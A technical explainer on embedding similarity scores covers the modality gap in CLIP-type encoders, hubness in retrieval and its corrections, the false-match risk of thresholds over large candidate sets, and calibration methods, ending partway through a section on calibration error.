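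When CLIP was trained from scratch on COCO from ordinary random weights, the distance between the centres of the image and text embeddings grew from 1.19 to 1.30. When the text embeddings were first rotated onto the image embeddings, the distance grew from 0.04 to 0.75. The loss can therefore open a gap without help from the starting weights, but the final gap was only 57% as large as with ordinary weights.

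In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) later tried to isolate the effect of the loss. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, gave both encoders identical images and made their embeddings overlap at the start. They then trained on 2,048 images until the loss reached zero. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two encoders' embeddings apart rose from 50% to 100%. But the squared distance between the centres of the two sets rose only from 0.00 to 0.06, compared with 0.67 in CLIP.

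Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) found a much wider gap in a similar experiment, reported in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and fed them differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits. The centres ended 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01, but only 0.07 apart at 0.09.

Mager and colleagues' explanation starts with pairs that the encoders can't rank correctly. Suppose a true pair scores 0.30 and the highest-scoring wrong match scores 0.40. At a temperature of 0.01, this mistake adds about 0.10/0.01 = 10 to the loss. Moving all the scores towards their average until these two are 0.05 apart halves the added loss, although the ranking is still wrong. One way to do this is to gather all the texts into a tight cluster far from the images, so a low temperature favours both a narrow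 band and a gap. This could also explain why Fahim and colleagues got such a small distance, since identical images leave almost no pairs that the encoders can't learn to rank. In a simulation by Liang and colleagues with six pairs, the barrier to closing the gap also disappeared once they removed two mismatched pairs.

CLIP also learns its temperature during training, which slows any narrowing of the gap. In *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified model in which the encoders already rank every pair correctly. Training can then reduce the loss by closing the gap, which spreads the cosines out, or by lowering the temperature, which magnifies the existing differences. The temperature falls faster, leaving little loss to reduce by closing the gap. They proved that the gap shrinks no faster than $1/(\log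 t)^2$, up to a constant factor, where $t$ is training time. Increasing $t$ from 10,000 to 100 million therefore lowers this bound only to a quarter of its earlier value. The proof assumes that the temperature can keep falling forever, whereas CLIP's stops at 0.01.

Researchers disagree about whether the starting cones matter. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) proves that with unlimited data, the lowest possible loss brings the two centres together, even if each encoder has to stay within a cone. It attributes the gap to dimension collapse, in which each encoder uses only some of the available dimensions. If images and texts use different ones, the centres can't meet. But small simulations in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) produced gaps even when the embeddings initially varied equally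 in every dimension, so collapse isn't necessary for a gap.

The theorem by Yi and colleagues describes the best possible arrangement, while Chowers and colleagues followed the path that training takes from two tight, distant clusters. Early steps remove the variation along the line between the clusters. After that, each item's attraction to its partner and repulsion from non-matching items cancel out along that line. Training aligns the items in all the other directions, and the loss gets close to zero with the gap still in place. In fifty random starts of CLIP, the clusters were tight compared with the distance between them, so this account is probably closer to what happens in practice.

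Another explanation is that captions contain less information than images. One caption can suit many photographs, and according to Yaras and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found evidence that this imbalance contributes to the gap. It can't be the only cause, because the experiments with two image encoders produced gaps without any captions. Still, the image and text regions do differ in content. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) broke down the embeddings of six encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, into features. Most features responded to both images and texts, but a few strong ones responded to only one and acted much like a constant added to all image embeddings or all text embeddings. Removing the one-sided features nearly closed the gap and hardly affected retrieval. This test used embeddings rebuilt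 from the features, and the rebuilt embeddings kept between 74% and 89% of the original variance.

Retraining can also narrow the gap, but its effect on accuracy depends on the method. When Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO in the ordinary way, the centres were 0.88 apart, the correct caption came first for 75.8% of images, and ImageNet accuracy was 51.9%. Raising the temperature to 0.7 reduced the distance to 0.02, but the correct caption came first for only 49.7% of images and ImageNet accuracy fell to 15.5%. Their own method keeps the temperature low and adds a few items of the same kind as the query to the wrong candidates, such as other images when the query is an image, so that moving the regions apart no longer reduces the loss. With 1% of such items, the distance was 0.12, the correct caption still came first for 75.8% of images, and ImageNet accuracy was 54.0%.

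*Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations* (Gupta, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cosine altogether. A small added network turns each embedding into a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and the score is the negative of a distance between two lists. This cut the distance between the image and text centres by 97–99% on five benchmarks, partly because all distances between such lists tend to be small. Relative to the spread within each modality, the gap on COCO fell by 52–78%. Thresholds fitted to the old cosine scores don't work on the new scores.

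### Each text carries its own offset

Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* that the modality gap barely affects retrieval but harms clustering, which depends on actual distances and not just their order. A yes-or-no threshold also depends on the actual scores. Moving the threshold would be enough only if the gap changed every image-text score by the same amount, but in real encoders the amount differs from one text to the next.

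Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, show this by splitting each embedding in two. Let $v$ be a vector of length one that points along the gap. An image embedding $x$ and a text embedding $t$ each have a coordinate along $v$, written $\beta_x$ and $\beta_t$, and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$x=x_\perp+\beta_x v,\qquad t=t_\perp+\beta_t v$$

The cross terms vanish in the dot product, which leaves

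$$x\cdot t=x_\perp\cdot t_\perp+\beta_x\beta_t$$

Now write $\beta_x$ as the average over all images, $\bar\beta$, plus the image's own deviation $r_x$:

$$x\cdot t=x_\perp\cdot t_\perp+\bar\beta\,\beta_t+r_x\beta_t$$

The middle term doesn't depend on the image, so a given text adds the same offset $\bar\beta\beta_t$ to every comparison. Texts with different values of $\beta_t$ add different offsets. If $\bar\beta$ is 0.40, texts with $\beta_t$ values of −0.40 and −0.50 have offsets of −0.16 and −0.20. This 0.04 difference is about a third of the gap between CLIP's average scores for mismatched and matched pairs.

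A single direction describes most of the gap. Across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, covering three CLIP and two SigLIP models, $v$ captured between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared distance between the centres.

The offsets vary enough between class names to change many decisions. Sharma and Saxena subtracted $\bar\beta v$ from the image embeddings before classifying them, which removes exactly the offset $\bar\beta\beta_t$ from each class name's score. This changed 27% of predictions, but would have changed none if all the class names had the same offset. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%, because 7.8% of all predictions went from right to wrong and only 5.8% from wrong to right.

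The remainder also gives each text its own average score. For any set of images with mean embedding $\mu$, the average score of a text $t$ is exactly $\mu\cdot t$. If none of the images show the concept named by the text, this average is the concept baseline. It includes the offset from the gap and the average of $x_\perp\cdot t_\perp$. Given the mean embedding of such images, computing the baseline takes a single dot product.

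### Four ways of removing the gap

"Removing the gap" can mean quite different things. Sharma and Saxena compared four operations on three tasks: classification; ordinary retrieval, where an image query searches only texts or a text query only images; and mixed retrieval, where a query searches one index containing both images and texts. The table shows the change from the untouched embeddings.

| Operation | Classification accuracy | Ordinary retrieval (recall) | Mixed retrieval (NDCG) |
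| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract the average coordinate along $v$ | −2.1 points | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the whole coordinate along $v$ | −2.1 points | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete it and rescale to length one | −9.1 points | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each modality's full mean and rescale | +2.5 points | −0.014 | +0.169 |

Recall is the share of correct items found near the top of the results. NDCG also weights correct items more heavily the higher they rank. Both range from 0 to 1.

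All four operations help mixed retrieval because the gap causes candidates to be ranked by type. In CLIP, two images lie on the same side along $v$, which raises their cosine, while an image and a text lie on opposite sides, which lowers it. Irrelevant images therefore rank above an image query's own caption. In a larger test of mixed retrieval, unmodified embeddings had an NDCG of 0.0002, and deleting the coordinate along $v$ raised it to 0.216. In ordinary retrieval, all the candidates are of one type, so this bias doesn't arise, and deleting the coordinate removes information that helps distinguish them.

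Rescaling the embeddings to unit length after the deletion also raises some candidates' scores more than others, for a reason unrelated to the query. An embedding with a coordinate of 0.6 along $v$ has a remainder of length 0.8, so rescaling multiplies its scores by 1.25. For a coordinate of 0.3, the remainder has length 0.95 and the factor is 1.05. When Sharma and Saxena corrected for the lengths, average recall rose from 0.707 to 0.844, close to the original 0.851.

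Subtracting the full means works better for classification, and the algebra suggests why. Before rescaling, the new score is

$$(x-\mu_I)\cdot(t-\mu_T)=x\cdot t-\mu_I\cdot t-x\cdot\mu_T+\mu_I\cdot\mu_T$$

The term $\mu_I\cdot t$ is the text's average score over all images, which is close to its concept baseline if few of the images show the concept. The last two terms are the same for every class name, so they don't affect which one scores highest. Subtracting the means therefore gives every class name the same average score. Subtracting only the coordinate along $v$ removes part of each average and may leave the averages more uneven than before.

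Chowers and colleagues remove from the gap vector any part that lies along the variation among the texts, then shift all the texts by what is left. For a given image, every text's score changes by the same amount, so classification accuracy stays the same. The shift also makes the classifications less sensitive to noise in the embeddings, such as rounding when they are stored. However, it doesn't change the differences between concept baselines, so it doesn't solve the problem of a shared threshold.

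The size of these effects is hard to predict for a new encoder. Sharma and Saxena fixed their predictions for another CLIP-type model before testing it. They correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, but only one of seven predicted ranges contained the measured value.

### One threshold for two concepts

Suppose a photo library uses a single threshold of 0.25 to detect both zebras and furniture. The concept baseline is 0.18 for "zebra" and 0.24 for "furniture", and images that show the concept score 0.06 higher on average. Scores are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.02.

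| | Zebra | Furniture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score when absent (baseline) | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Average score when present | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| False positive rate at 0.25 | 0.02% | 31% |
| True positive rate at 0.25 | 31% | 99% |
| Precision if 1% of images show the concept | 93% | 3% |

The threshold is 3.5 standard deviations above the zebra baseline but only half a standard deviation above the furniture baseline. Among 100,000 photographs without the concept, the library would wrongly label about 23 as zebras and about 31,000 as furniture. It would also miss more than two thirds of the real zebras. Raising the threshold to 0.31 would cut the false positive rate for furniture to 0.02%, but the library would find almost no zebras.

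The encoder ranks images equally well for both concepts, as the AUROC shows. With a threshold of 0.21 for zebras and 0.27 for furniture, both would have a true positive rate of 93% and a false positive rate of 7%. A separate threshold for each concept can correct for different baselines, but it can't help where images without the concept score as high as images with it.

A normal distribution approximates most of the scores reasonably well. In *Variational Adapter for Cross-modal Similarity Representation* (2026), fine-tuned CLIP models produced roughly normal scores in a test with one match for every 5,000 other pairs. The furniture figure of 31% depends on the middle of the distribution, so a slightly different shape would change it little. The zebra figure of 0.02% depends on the far tail, where a small departure from normality could multiply the number of false positives several times.

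Pooling the scores of many concepts hides how much their false positive rates differ. If the library tests equal numbers of zebra-free and furniture-free images together, the average score is 0.21, the standard deviation is 0.036, and the false positive rate at the 0.25 threshold is about 15%. That rate is half the real rate for furniture and more than 600 times the real rate for zebras.

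## Why do some items match almost everything?

Each stored item has its own average score with queries, just as each text has its own average score with images. An item with a high enough average becomes a hub, meaning it is a nearest neighbour of unusually many others.

### Counting neighbours

The usual measure comes from Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*. Let $N_k(x)$ be the number of other items that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. Every item has exactly $k$ nearest neighbours, so the average of $N_k$ is always $k$, and only its spread can vary. The skew of the counts measures hubness:

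$$S_{N_k}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(N_k-\mu_{N_k})^3\big]}{\sigma_{N_k}^3}$$

where $\mu_{N_k}$ and $\sigma_{N_k}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts. The skew is zero if the counts spread evenly on both sides of the average. It is large and positive if a few items have enormous counts and most have fewer than $k$. A second measure, which *GICDM* (2026) describes, is the share of antihubs, items that are nobody's near neighbour.

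Radovanović and colleagues generated 10,000 random points with coordinates distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, then counted how often each point appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the other points, using Euclidean distance. The skew of these counts rose from 0.12 in 3 dimensions to 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. With normally distributed coordinates, it reached 19.21 in 100 dimensions.

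### Why the centre produces hubs

Take points with $d$ independent normal coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared distance from a fixed point $x$ to a random point $y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-y\|^2=\|x\|^2+d$$

because the cross term $-2\,x\cdot y$ averages to zero. A point near the centre is therefore closer than average to everything else, in any number of dimensions. In three dimensions this hardly matters, because a point at the edge has neighbours of its own close by. In 100 dimensions, no point has anything really close. Most points are about 10 from the centre, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and about 14.1 from one another. A point two standard deviations nearer the centre is on average 13.2 from the others. The difference of 0.9 is about one standard deviation of the distances, and that head start puts the point on many lists of nearest neighbours.

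Points near the centre of a dataset tend to be closer to the other points, and Radovanović and colleagues proved that this advantage grows with the number of dimensions. In their uniform data, the correlation between a point's distance from the centre and how often it appeared among other points' nearest neighbours was −0.02 in 3 dimensions, −0.80 in 20 and −0.87 in 100.

With cosine similarity, an item's head start across all queries is its average score with them, which is highest for items that point towards the mean query. Cosine similarity produced no comparable skew on the normally distributed points because their directions are spread evenly around the origin. Real embeddings cluster in a cone, so their mean is far from zero. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) shows that hubs near the centre persist under cosine distance.

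Real collections also contain clusters, each with its own centre. In most of the 50 datasets that Radovanović and colleagues examined, how often a point appeared among other points' nearest neighbours depended more on its distance from the centre of its own cluster than on its distance from the overall centre. Text embeddings cluster by topic, which makes the overall centre less important, so a text hub may produce false matches mostly with texts on its own subject.

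### How strong hubness is in current encoders

The severity varies widely. *HypRAG* (2026) ran 6,980 search queries against 100,000 passages and recorded the top ten results for each. With embeddings taken from a special summary token, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in any top ten. Filling the 69,800 places at random would leave out about half the passages, but here about 2,550 passages filled them all, appearing an average of 27 times each. *HypRAG* tested this encoder as a baseline for a different design, so it may not be the strongest available.

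SigLIP 2 has a milder form of this problem. In *MINER*, Alquwayfili, AlMeshal and colleagues (2026) searched 3,248 cluttered photographs with 8,231 captions, using a score that combined the whole picture with crops of it. If the results were spread evenly, each photograph would appear in the top ten for about 25 captions. The most frequent one appeared for 212, while 1.6% of the photographs appeared for none, and the skew of the counts was 2.35. In *NeighborRetr*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP produced a long tail of images that appeared very often in the top 15, mostly as wrong matches. The correct matches tended to be images that appeared less often.

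Class names can become hubs too, and closing the modality gap can make this worse. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other along the gap vector $g$, the difference between their centres. Class names sit at different positions along the gap, so the shift favours names with a large value of $-g\cdot t_c$, where $t_c$ is the name's embedding. When the shift was just strong enough to bring the two centres together, this value had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of predictions each class received, across ten datasets. Its correlation with the number of previously correctly classified images that each class took over was 0.78. A small shift often spread the predictions more evenly and raised accuracy, but a large one did the opposite.

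### One text that beats human captions

A hub text's average cosine with a set of images can be at most $\|\mu_I\|$, the length of the mean image embedding $\mu_I$. It reaches this maximum when its embedding points in the same direction as $\mu_I$. CLIP's images have an average cosine of 0.47 with one another, so the maximum is $\sqrt{0.47}$, or about 0.69, more than twice the 0.30 that a correct caption typically gets.

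CLIP's text encoder doesn't normally map texts to the mean image embedding, but Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, searched for a text that comes close. They computed the mean, trained a model to turn embeddings back into text, and replaced tokens one at a time to raise the average score. For one version of CLIP, this produced a meaningless string of 23 tokens beginning "today color photo". Its average cosine with COCO test images was 0.337, compared with 0.304 for human-written captions, and it outscored the human caption on 78.6% of the images.

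The same search worked on ten encoders, with win rates of 52% to 90% on COCO. Because the search had used other COCO images, a collection with less familiar objects is a harder test. Win rates on that collection were 35% to 71%, and the encoder that had reached 90% on COCO dropped to 41%.

No single threshold can reject such a text without also rejecting many correct captions. The scores of the string and of the human captions both had a standard deviation of about 0.03. If they are roughly normal, a threshold at the human average of 0.304 rejects half the correct captions and still accepts the string for about 85% of the images. Search also became less accurate when Deguchi and colleagues added one copy of the string to a caption index. The share of images whose top result was correct fell from 50.5% to 44.2%, and for the worst-affected encoder from 70.4% to 41.1%. Adding a random caption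 changed nothing, so ordinary captions are rarely such strong hubs.

Images can also match almost everything. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) reports that in ImageBind, an encoder for several kinds of data, images had an average cosine similarity of 0.311 with their own captions. An image altered so that its embedding pointed towards the centre of the text query embeddings had a higher average, 0.392, across all the queries.

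### What a hub does to a threshold

Suppose a semantic cache holds 1,000 questions. For 990 of them, a threshold accepts 0.1% of unrelated new questions. For the other ten, which are hubs, it accepts 20%. If the scores are normally distributed, a hub's average score has to be only 2.25 standard deviations higher than an ordinary question's to produce this difference.

The average false positive rate is only 0.3%, but two thirds of the false matches come from the 1% of stored questions that are hubs, each of which would accept one unrelated question in five. An auditor who tests 100 stored questions chosen at random has a 35% chance of missing all ten hubs, and would then report a rate of about 0.1%. Lowering the hubs' false positive rate to 0.1% would require raising the threshold by 2.25 standard deviations for every stored question, which would reject many real matches. In a pipeline that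 joins matching pairs into groups, as Tencent's deduplication does, a single hub can also merge documents that have nothing else in common.

Hubness can occur even when a fixed distance limit, instead of rank, decides which points count as neighbours, although Radovanović and colleagues remark that it doesn't. A limit doesn't force every item to have $k$ neighbours, so an isolated query may match nothing. But a point near the centre is still closer to the other points on average and has more of them within the limit.

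### Four corrections

All four corrections compare a score with the same item's other scores, so a hub counts as a match only if its score is higher than usual for that hub. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between query $i$ and item $j$.

Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which Conneau and colleagues introduced for word translation in 2018, subtracts two local averages:

$$\mathrm{CSLS}_{ij}=2s_{ij}-r_i-c_j$$

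Here $r_i$ is the average cosine of query $i$ with its $k$ nearest items, and $c_j$ is the average cosine of item $j$ with its $k$ nearest queries, which is high for a hub.

The inverted softmax turns the usual softmax on its side. Instead of comparing the items for one query, it compares the queries for one item:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}/T}}{\sum_{i'}e^{s_{i'j}/T}}$$

where $T$ is a temperature. Many queries score highly with a hub, so its denominator is large.

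A live system receives queries one at a time and can't sum over future ones. Querybank normalisation therefore computes the denominator from a stored bank of earlier queries, often the training queries.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, balance the queries as well as the items. Sinkhorn normalisation starts from the grid of values $e^{s_{ij}/T}$ and rescales its rows and columns in turn until all rows have the same sum and all columns have the same sum. The result has the form

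$$\pi_{ij}=a_i\,e^{s_{ij}/T}\,b_j$$

with one factor $a_i$ per query and one factor $b_j$ per item.

In this invented example, three queries belong to items A, B and H respectively, and H is a hub. CSLS uses $k=2$, and the other two methods use $T=0.1$.

| Query and item | Real match? | Cosine | CSLS | Inverted softmax | Sinkhorn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and A | yes | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
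| 1 and B | no | 0.30 | −0.400 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 1 and H | no | 0.65 | −0.025 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 2 and A | no | 0.25 | −0.450 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 2 and B | yes | 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 2 and H | no | 0.55 | −0.100 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 and A | no | 0.30 | −0.375 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 and B | no | 0.20 | −0.500 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 3 and H | yes | 0.75 | 0.275 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

By raw cosine, H is the nearest item to all three queries, and no threshold separates the matches from the rest. Query 1's cosines with its two nearest items average (0.65 + 0.60)/2 = 0.625, and item A's cosines with its two nearest queries average (0.60 + 0.30)/2 = 0.45, so CSLS for query 1 and A is 1.20 − 0.625 − 0.45 = 0.125. H's cosines with its two nearest queries average 0.70, so CSLS for query 1 and H is −0.025. All three methods rank every query's true match first, and in this small example each also allows a single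 threshold to separate the matches from the rest.

The gains on real data are smaller. Alquwayfili and colleagues compared corrections for SigLIP 2 on two sets of cluttered photographs, measuring the percentage of captions for which the right photograph came first:

| Correction | COCO photographs | Flickr photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.7 | 49.0 |
| CSLS | 51.5 | 51.8 |
| Sinkhorn | 50.7 | 52.7 |

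CSLS needed no tuning, while Sinkhorn's results varied by up to 8 points depending on the temperature. Estimating the item averages from a separate bank of queries barely lowered CSLS's score, which was 51.4 on the COCO photographs. On the standard COCO test, CSLS raised CLIP's score from 36.3 to 42.7.

Querybank normalisation did badly in the same comparison. At its best temperature it raised CLIP's score on the standard COCO test only to 38.2, and at its default temperature of 0.05 the score fell to 13.1. Alquwayfili and colleagues attribute the drop to the narrow range of the encoders' cosines. That is hard to reconcile with their Sinkhorn results, in which a single round improved accuracy at an even lower temperature of 0.02. The drop may have more to do with how they set up the bank.

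The bank also has to resemble the queries the system actually receives. Pan and colleagues found that both the inverted softmax and Sinkhorn normalisation lost accuracy when the bank's queries differed greatly from the stored items, and Sinkhorn lost more. To address this, they added a second bank made up of items.

Some of CSLS's benefit may be limited to small collections. As Alquwayfili and colleagues added unrelated photographs to the 3,248 from COCO, the gain for SigLIP 2 fell from 3.2 points to 0.3 at 8,862 photographs and to zero at 11,232. CLIP still gained 4.0 points at 8,862. CSLS also left the worst hubs largely in place. It cut the share of photographs that no query retrieved from 1.6% to 0.4%, but the photograph retrieved most often still appeared in the top ten for 182 queries, down from 212.

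### Which corrected scores can take a threshold?

All these gains concern ranking, and a better ranking doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. With a fixed bank, the inverted softmax does give a usable score, because requiring $p_{ij}\ge\theta$ is the same as requiring

$$s_{ij}\ge T\ln\theta+T\ln\sum_{i'}e^{s_{i'j}/T}$$

The right-hand side depends only on the item, so each item gets its own threshold on the raw cosine. With $\theta=0.5$ and the three queries above as the bank, the thresholds are 0.54 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.72 for H. Duplicating every query in the bank halves $p_{ij}$, so $p_{ij}$ isn't the probability of a match, and $\theta$ has to change with the bank.

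The item half of CSLS, $s_{ij}-c_j$, also amounts to a separate threshold for each item, and it stays in units of cosine. The query half subtracts $r_i$, which is the same for every item. It therefore can't change the ranking for a query, but it does change which queries pass a threshold. This helps if some queries score highly with everything, but it also favours queries that have no match. For example, a new query with no match might score 0.20 with A and B and 0.50 with H. With the item half alone, its best score is −0.175, which is 0.225 below the weakest real match, at 0.05. With the full CSLS formula, its best score is −0.05 and the weakest real match scores 0.025, so the margin shrinks to 0.075.

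CSLS can also penalise a query with many real matches. If its ten nearest items are all correct and all score 0.6, then $r_i$ is also 0.6, and none of them scores above it.

Sinkhorn scores are suitable only for re-ranking. If every row sums to one, at least one candidate in a row of three must score 1/3 or more, even if all three are wrong, and a query's five real matches can average no more than 0.2. The scores also depend on the whole batch, so adding one query can change the decisions for the others.

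### The best of many candidates

Even without hubs, a system that accepts its best match makes more false matches as its collection grows. If each non-match passes the threshold with probability $p$, and the $n$ candidates are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each non-matching candidate has a 0.1% chance of passing the threshold, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 1,000 passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 10,000 candidates, it is more than 99.99%. Keeping the chance at 5% for 1,000 candidates requires a false positive rate of about 0.005% per pair. If scores are normally distributed, this raises the threshold from 3.1 to 3.9 standard deviations above the average non-match. A semantic cache that worked well with its first thousand questions can therefore fail as it grows, even if the encoder and threshold stay the same. Similar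 candidates tend to pass or fail together, which lowers the chance of at least one false match. For other relationships between the scores, the chance can be as high as $np$, where $n$ is the number of candidates and $p$ is the false positive rate per pair.

The effect appears in a real threshold used for OODConceptBench, an October 2026 benchmark that tests whether image-text encoders recognise 560 unusual concepts. To pick out the harder images, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, needed a CLIP score that an image unrelated to every prompt would not reach. They took 5,000 pictures of handwritten digits, found each picture's highest cosine similarity with any prompt in a list, and set the threshold at the largest of these values plus their standard deviation. The threshold averaged 0.274 with 20 prompts, 0.302 with 60, and 0.303 with the full vocabulary of 200.

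If the prompts had been independent, the rise from 60 to 200 would have been about as large as the rise from 20 to 60. A few kinds of prompt probably score highest on digits, and the smaller samples already included some of them. The difference between 0.274 and 0.303 matters because the harder set consists of images that score below the threshold for their own concept. Lowering the threshold by 5% would have cut that set from 14,285 images to 10,396.

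Luo and colleagues compared 37 encoders using a second calibration that accounts for the number of candidates. For each encoder, they took 2,000 background images from four standard datasets and found each image's highest cosine with any of 553 prompts. They sorted these 2,000 values from lowest to highest and used the 1,901st as the threshold. A new background image drawn in the same way then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold with any prompt, even if the prompts' scores are related. The thresholds ranged from 0.10 for a SigLIP model to 0.58 for a small CLIP-type model, and all five versions of OpenAI's CLIP were close to 0.30.

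The 5% applies to the whole vocabulary and only to images like those in the four datasets. Spread evenly across the prompts, it would allow each one a false positive rate of about 0.01%. If a few hub prompts cause most of the false matches, the shared threshold must be strict enough to limit those matches, which makes it stricter than necessary for the other prompts.

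## How is a raw score calibrated, and how is a threshold chosen?

The scale of similarity scores varies between encoders, and the simplest fix is to convert the scores to a new scale without changing the embeddings. Two popular evaluation metrics do this with a fixed formula and no labelled pairs.

### Fixed rescalings

BERTScore grades a generated text by comparing the embeddings of its tokens with those of a reference text, and its raw values crowd near the top of the scale. *BERTScore* (2019) therefore introduced a baseline $b$, the average score of a million pairs of random sentences from the web. Each raw score $R$ becomes

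$$\hat R=\frac{R-b}{1-b}$$

so an average random pair gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The paper offers this only as an aid to readability, since the ranking stays the same.

Rescaling sets zero at the score of those random sentences, which may not match the score of unrelated texts in one's own data. In *RECOM* (2026), a test of metrics on answers to Reddit questions, language models' answers had raw scores of 85.3% to 86.6%, while randomly mismatched answers had 84.2%. After rescaling, the models' answers scored 19.8% to 26.6%, and the mismatched ones scored 13.8% rather than 0. These figures imply a $b$ of about 0.82, below the mismatched answers' raw score of 0.842, probably because Reddit answers resemble one another more than random web sentences do. *RECOM* recommends reporting a random baseline from one's own data even after rescaling.

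CLIPScore, which measures how well a caption fits an image, sets negative cosines to zero and multiplies the rest by 2.5. According to a footnote that *Faster Diffusion* (2023) quotes, the factor stretches an observed range of roughly 0 to 0.4 onto 0 to 1. Some papers skip the multiplication, so the same caption quality can be reported as 0.75 in one paper and 0.3 in another. *CLIPScore* (2021) warns that larger CLIP models might have a different range. The factor also makes wrong captions look better than they are. For mismatched construction pictures, it raises the average cosine of 0.178 to 0.45, which a reader could easily mistake for a partial match.

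Both formulas rescale the scores linearly, and neither uses human judgements. A rescaled 0.5 therefore still doesn't indicate how similar two items are or how likely they are to match.

### Three maps fitted to labelled pairs

Calibration uses judged pairs, with cosines $s_i$ and labels $y_i$, to fit an increasing map $g$ such that $g(s)$ estimates the average label of pairs with cosine $s$. If the labels are 0 for a non-match and 1 for a match, this average is the probability of a match. If they are human ratings between 0 and 1, it is the mean rating.

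Platt scaling, named after John Platt, uses an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

$$g(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The slope $a$ stretches the band of scores, and $b$ shifts it, so that $g(s)$ is 0.5 at $s=-b/a$. For yes-or-no labels, the usual fit minimises the log-loss, which is the sum over all pairs of the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. For ratings, Tacheny minimises the squared error.

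*Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, points out that the sigmoid follows from assuming normally distributed scores with the same variance for matches and non-matches. If the means are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, the standard deviation is $\sigma$ and the base rate is $\pi$, then

$$a=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2},\qquad b=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}-\frac{\mu_1^2-\mu_0^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The invented zebra scores had a mean of 0.24 for photographs with a zebra and 0.18 for those without, both with a standard deviation of 0.02. If half the photographs show a zebra, $a$ is 150 and $b$ is −31.5, and the probability that a photograph shows a zebra passes 0.5 at a cosine of 0.21.

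Beta calibration adds a third parameter. With $u=(s+1)/2$, which moves the cosine into the range from 0 to 1,

$$g(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c+a\ln u-b\ln(1-u))}},\qquad a,b>0$$

This curve can rise at different rates near the top and bottom of the scale. It follows from assuming that the scores have Beta distributions, a family for values between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no labels, it can be fitted as a logistic regression on $\ln u$ and $\ln(1-u)$. *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) notes that beta calibration can leave already calibrated scores unchanged, which Platt's sigmoid can't do. The scores stay unchanged when $a$ and $b$ are 1 and $c$ is 0.

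Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) defines it as the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this function exactly. It sorts the pairs by score and starts with each pair's label as its value. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it merges the two and replaces both with their average, repeating until the values never decrease.

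The ten invented pairs from the start show the difference. The best-fitting sigmoid has $a=11.16$ and $b=-5.34$.

| Pair | Cosine | Real match? | Sigmoid | Isotonic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.68 | yes | 0.90 | 1 |
| B | 0.61 | yes | 0.81 | 1 |
| C | 0.57 | no | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.52 | yes | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.44 | no | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| F | 0.39 | yes | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| G–J | 0.31 and below | no | 0.13 and below | 0 |

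F is a match but scores below E, which is not a match, so the algorithm replaces both labels with their average, 0.5. It does the same with D and C.

Isotonic regression treats every score of 0.61 or more as a certain match based on only two pairs. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) warns of this kind of overfitting with small samples, and adds that the sigmoid needs less data if its shape is right but is biased if it isn't. As a rough guide to how many pairs a step needs, if 80% of the pairs at some score are matches, an estimate from 20 of them has a standard error of 0.09, and reducing that to 0.025 takes 256 pairs. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) reports Rüping's finding that a few outlying scores can also distort both fits. Any map should be tested on pairs that weren't used to fit it.

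### Measuring calibration

The usual test sorts pairs into bins by calibrated score and compares the average score in each bin with the average label. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\bar y_k-\bar g_k\big|$$

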